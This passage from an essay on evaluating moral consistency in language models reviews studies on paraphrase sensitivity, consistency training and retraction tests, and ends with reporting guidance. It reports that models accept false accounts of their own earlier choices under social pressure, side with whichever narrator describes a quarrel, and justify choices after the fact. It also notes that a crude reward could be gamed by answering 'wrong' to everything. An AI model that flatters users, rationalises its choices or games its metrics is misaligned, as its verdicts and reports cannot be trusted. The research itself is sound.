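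Even so, a measure of predictability is not enough to conclude that a model cannot be trusted. That depends on what people would use the model for, how much harm a wrong answer would do and how well the alternatives perform. A model can also be predictable because it misses things that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test that altered the meaning of 30 descriptions of behaviour by changing a few words. In one, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and in the revised version, before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating of the debtor fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. This is only one item and an old, small model, but a test that used only paraphrases would have counted this stability as a success.

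### What training for consistency would improve

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) give some evidence in *Consistency Is Not Validity* about whether a more consistent model would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They then trained Gemma-4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to argue about them from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory.

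For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, then compared every pair in both orders and judged which was better. If its preference changed when the order was reversed, the researchers recorded a tie. They rewarded the model for writing arguments that won, but applied the reward only to the final answers, not to the preceding reasoning.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
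| Verdict changes when options are reversed (ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to option order, but did not improve on the last three measures. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency differs from validity and that researchers should evaluate the two separately.

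I would put the result slightly differently in one respect, since siding with the narrator from both perspectives is itself a kind of inconsistency.

A model that backs the husband when he describes a quarrel and the wife when she describes it has given opposed verdicts on the same quarrel, at least if they can't both be in the right. So the training made the model more consistent when the options changed places, but not when the narrator changed. The model even became less consistent at comparing arguments written by people. Reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

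The study is limited to one small model, trained once in each configuration and never directly rewarded for consistent verdicts. Accuracy on the fables fell by only 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), and the test accepts only one correct moral for each fable. The researchers also produced the same pattern without training, by showing the untrained model four selected examples. Its verdict then changed with the option order in only 2.1% of pairs, while it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

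Expressivists can accept most of the criticism about validity, even though the word "validity" suggests the assertion reading, on which better training would produce more true verdicts. For example, they can object to a verdict that rests on a user's false description of what happened, because the description is an ordinary factual claim.

Training on a crude score could do some harm. A developer who trained the model to lower the 12% in the invented data would reward it equally for fixing an order effect and for dropping its remark about what was admirable in the act. The model could reach 0% by answering "wrong" to everything.

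### Showing a model both of its answers

Researchers might try to find out which reading fits a model by showing it two of its answers that conflict. Someone who has made two incompatible assertions should withdraw one, whereas someone with mixed feelings can keep both and explain the reasons for each.

This test can help distinguish contradiction from ambivalence, but it is less useful for choosing between cognitivism and expressivism. Cognitivists and expressivists both expect people to give up one of two conflicting overall verdicts, and to weigh considerations for and against an act.

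A model's response may also reflect phrases and habits learned in training. Training data contains many apologies for inconsistency and many balanced discussions, and a model can produce either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that a retraction may mean little. Researchers asked 15 models to make a choice and then calmly told them that they had chosen something else. Some models reliably corrected this, but gave up the same preferences under slight social pressure. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time when its first answer included reasons, and 51.7% of the time when it gave only its choice.

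Models can also retract too rarely. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tends to stick to an earlier answer that it can see, but only if the answer is its own. When researchers attributed the answer to another model, the model being tested changed its answer about equally often whether the earlier one was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). So a model might stick to a verdict merely because the verdict is its own.

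The reasons a model gives are weak evidence too. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a model's explanation supported whichever choice the model had already stated. When researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model did recover that reason. The tendency to justify a stated choice is another reason to ask for a model's principles before its verdicts.

Some controls would make the test more informative. Researchers could show the model pairs of consistent answers and see whether it apologizes for those too. They could also include answers it never gave, attribute the same pair to the model and to someone else, and ask about the pair without suggesting that anything is wrong. If the model withdraws a verdict only when the two verdicts conflict, and then sticks to the remaining one in new cases, it is at least sensitive to the conflict.

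### Reasoning under "if"

Researchers could also test models on the sentences that caused trouble for early expressivists, by checking whether a model that accepts both premises of the argument about lying and the little brother also accepts its conclusion.

Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* treats such "if" sentences as a way to check whether a set of attitudes is defensible. Suppose a politician thinks he must not lie but may break promises. We can criticize this combination, which Blackburn calls a fracture in the politician's attitudes, by saying "if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises". Blackburn also points out that a football fan can say "if Tottenham sucks then Everton is even worse" without anyone concluding that sucking is a mysterious property of football teams.

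If quasi-realists are right, people whose moral judgments are attitudes will reason with "if" just as people with moral beliefs do. Passing the test is therefore consistent with both readings. A model that fails might be using "wrong" like "boo", or it might be bad at logic, so researchers should also test it on inferences of the same form about ordinary facts.

A model can also pass easily if it has learned the form of the argument. It could complete "if blicking is wrong, then getting your brother to blick is wrong" without knowing what blicking is. A harder test would require the model to make the inference during a practical task. For example, a model might agree that if a charity lied to its donors, nobody should recommend it. Later, while drafting a list of charities to recommend, it would find a document showing that one of them had lied. If it leaves that charity out without being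 reminded of the rule, its judgment has some influence on what it does. But this would still not show whether the judgment is more like a belief or an attitude.

Philosophers have long watched people retract claims, weigh considerations and make conditional arguments, but they have not settled whether value judgments are assertions or attitudes. The same behaviour in language models, which learned it from people, is unlikely to settle the question.

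### What a study should report

A study should print the full questions, say who judged them equivalent, and give abstentions and "either is acceptable" their own codes. Before reporting any effect of wording, it should report how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated and how much it depends on option order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that dilemmas on which a model gave different verdicts when the prompt was repeated were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. An average flip rate therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included, so they should report easy and hard questions separately.

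Researchers should then sort the differing pairs by type, as in the table above, and state the premise behind each flag. For example, a researcher who counts two conflicting obligations as inconsistent should state the premise that obligations can't conflict, or that "must" expresses being for doing the act. Readers who reject the premise can then subtract those pairs from the total.

Counts and intervals also affect what a study can conclude. Madur tested ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed in a person's demographic group. With extra reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1's inconsistency fell from 0.30 to 0.10, which is a change from three scenarios to only one. Even with 100 pairs, a rate of 4% has a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 9.8%. Madur's inconsistency measure also doesn't show which group got the harsher verdict.

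Researchers should also include pairs of questions that deserve different answers, so a model can't score well by ignoring the details. And if they claim that a model lacks values, knowledge or trustworthiness, they should say what evidence they have besides the score.

For the invented data, a fair summary might read:

> The model's answers differed in 12 of 100 pairs. In four, it reliably called an act wrong under one wording and not wrong under the other. In two, it said that opposite acts were required, which is inconsistent only if obligations can't conflict. Three differences depended on the order of the options, two involved an abstention, and one concerned a single aspect of the act. Users could receive opposite verdicts in nine of the pairs. We did not test whether the model accepts the verdicts it gives.
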